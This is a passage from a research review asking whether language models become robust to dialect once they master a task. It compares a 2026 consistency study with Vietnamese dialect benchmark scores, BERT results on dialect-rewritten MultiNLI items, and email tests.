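If better models were also more consistent, dialect would need no separate remedy. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that models become consistent on a task once they master it. They tested nine open-weight models on six datasets, from film reviews to graduate-level science questions. Each model answered 100 questions per dataset under 24 conditions, which combined two prompt wordings, two numbers of solved examples, two temperatures and three noise settings. The noise settings were no noise, a different character in place of each space, and a random string at both ends of the prompt. A model counted as consistent on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times.

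On the film reviews, the models were 95% to 97% accurate and were consistent on 81% to 94% of the questions. Across all models and datasets, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest that researchers may need to pay less attention to robustness, because it should improve as models do.

This link is partly arithmetic, since a model that is almost always right can rarely give inconsistent answers. It also comes largely from comparing easy datasets with hard ones, and two models with similar accuracy on the same dataset can still differ in consistency. On BoolQ, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within a point of each other in accuracy, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller one on 56%.

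The main limitation is that none of the 24 conditions contains dialect. A model can ignore a random string at the end of a prompt, but it has to understand a dialect word in a premise.

The Vietnamese benchmark is a more direct check. Besides NLI, Tran and colleagues tested models on multiple-choice reading questions, and several did very well in standard Vietnamese. Speakers rewrote the questions and answer options in dialect but left the passages in the standard variety. Each score is based on 100 questions.

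| Model | Standard | Average of six varieties | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94 | 93.8 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94 | 94.2 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 92 | 88.0 | 4.0 |
| Vistral 7B | 88 | 87.2 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87 | 83.2 | 3.8 |

GPT-4o and Gemma 2 fit the argument, because they had nearly mastered the task and lost almost nothing. Qwen2.5 3B was only two points behind them on standard text but lost four points on dialect. Vistral, a model adapted to Vietnamese, started with a score similar to Llama's but lost much less. Familiarity with the language may therefore matter as well as skill at the task.

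GPT-4o was far from mastering NLI, with a score of 74%, and it lost 2.8 points on average. A larger model can also lose more than a smaller one. On the rewritten MultiNLI items from Dacon and colleagues, BERT-large lost 17.1 points and BERT-base lost 5.0, although both started from almost the same accuracy.

Most of these dialect results come from models released in 2024 or earlier, and current models may well lose less accuracy. The email tests by Chen and colleagues are a reason for caution, although they do not involve NLI. Plain rewordings of the email questions hardly affected GPT-5.6 Terra, as Ashury-Tahan and colleagues would expect, but English dialects lowered its accuracy by about three points.
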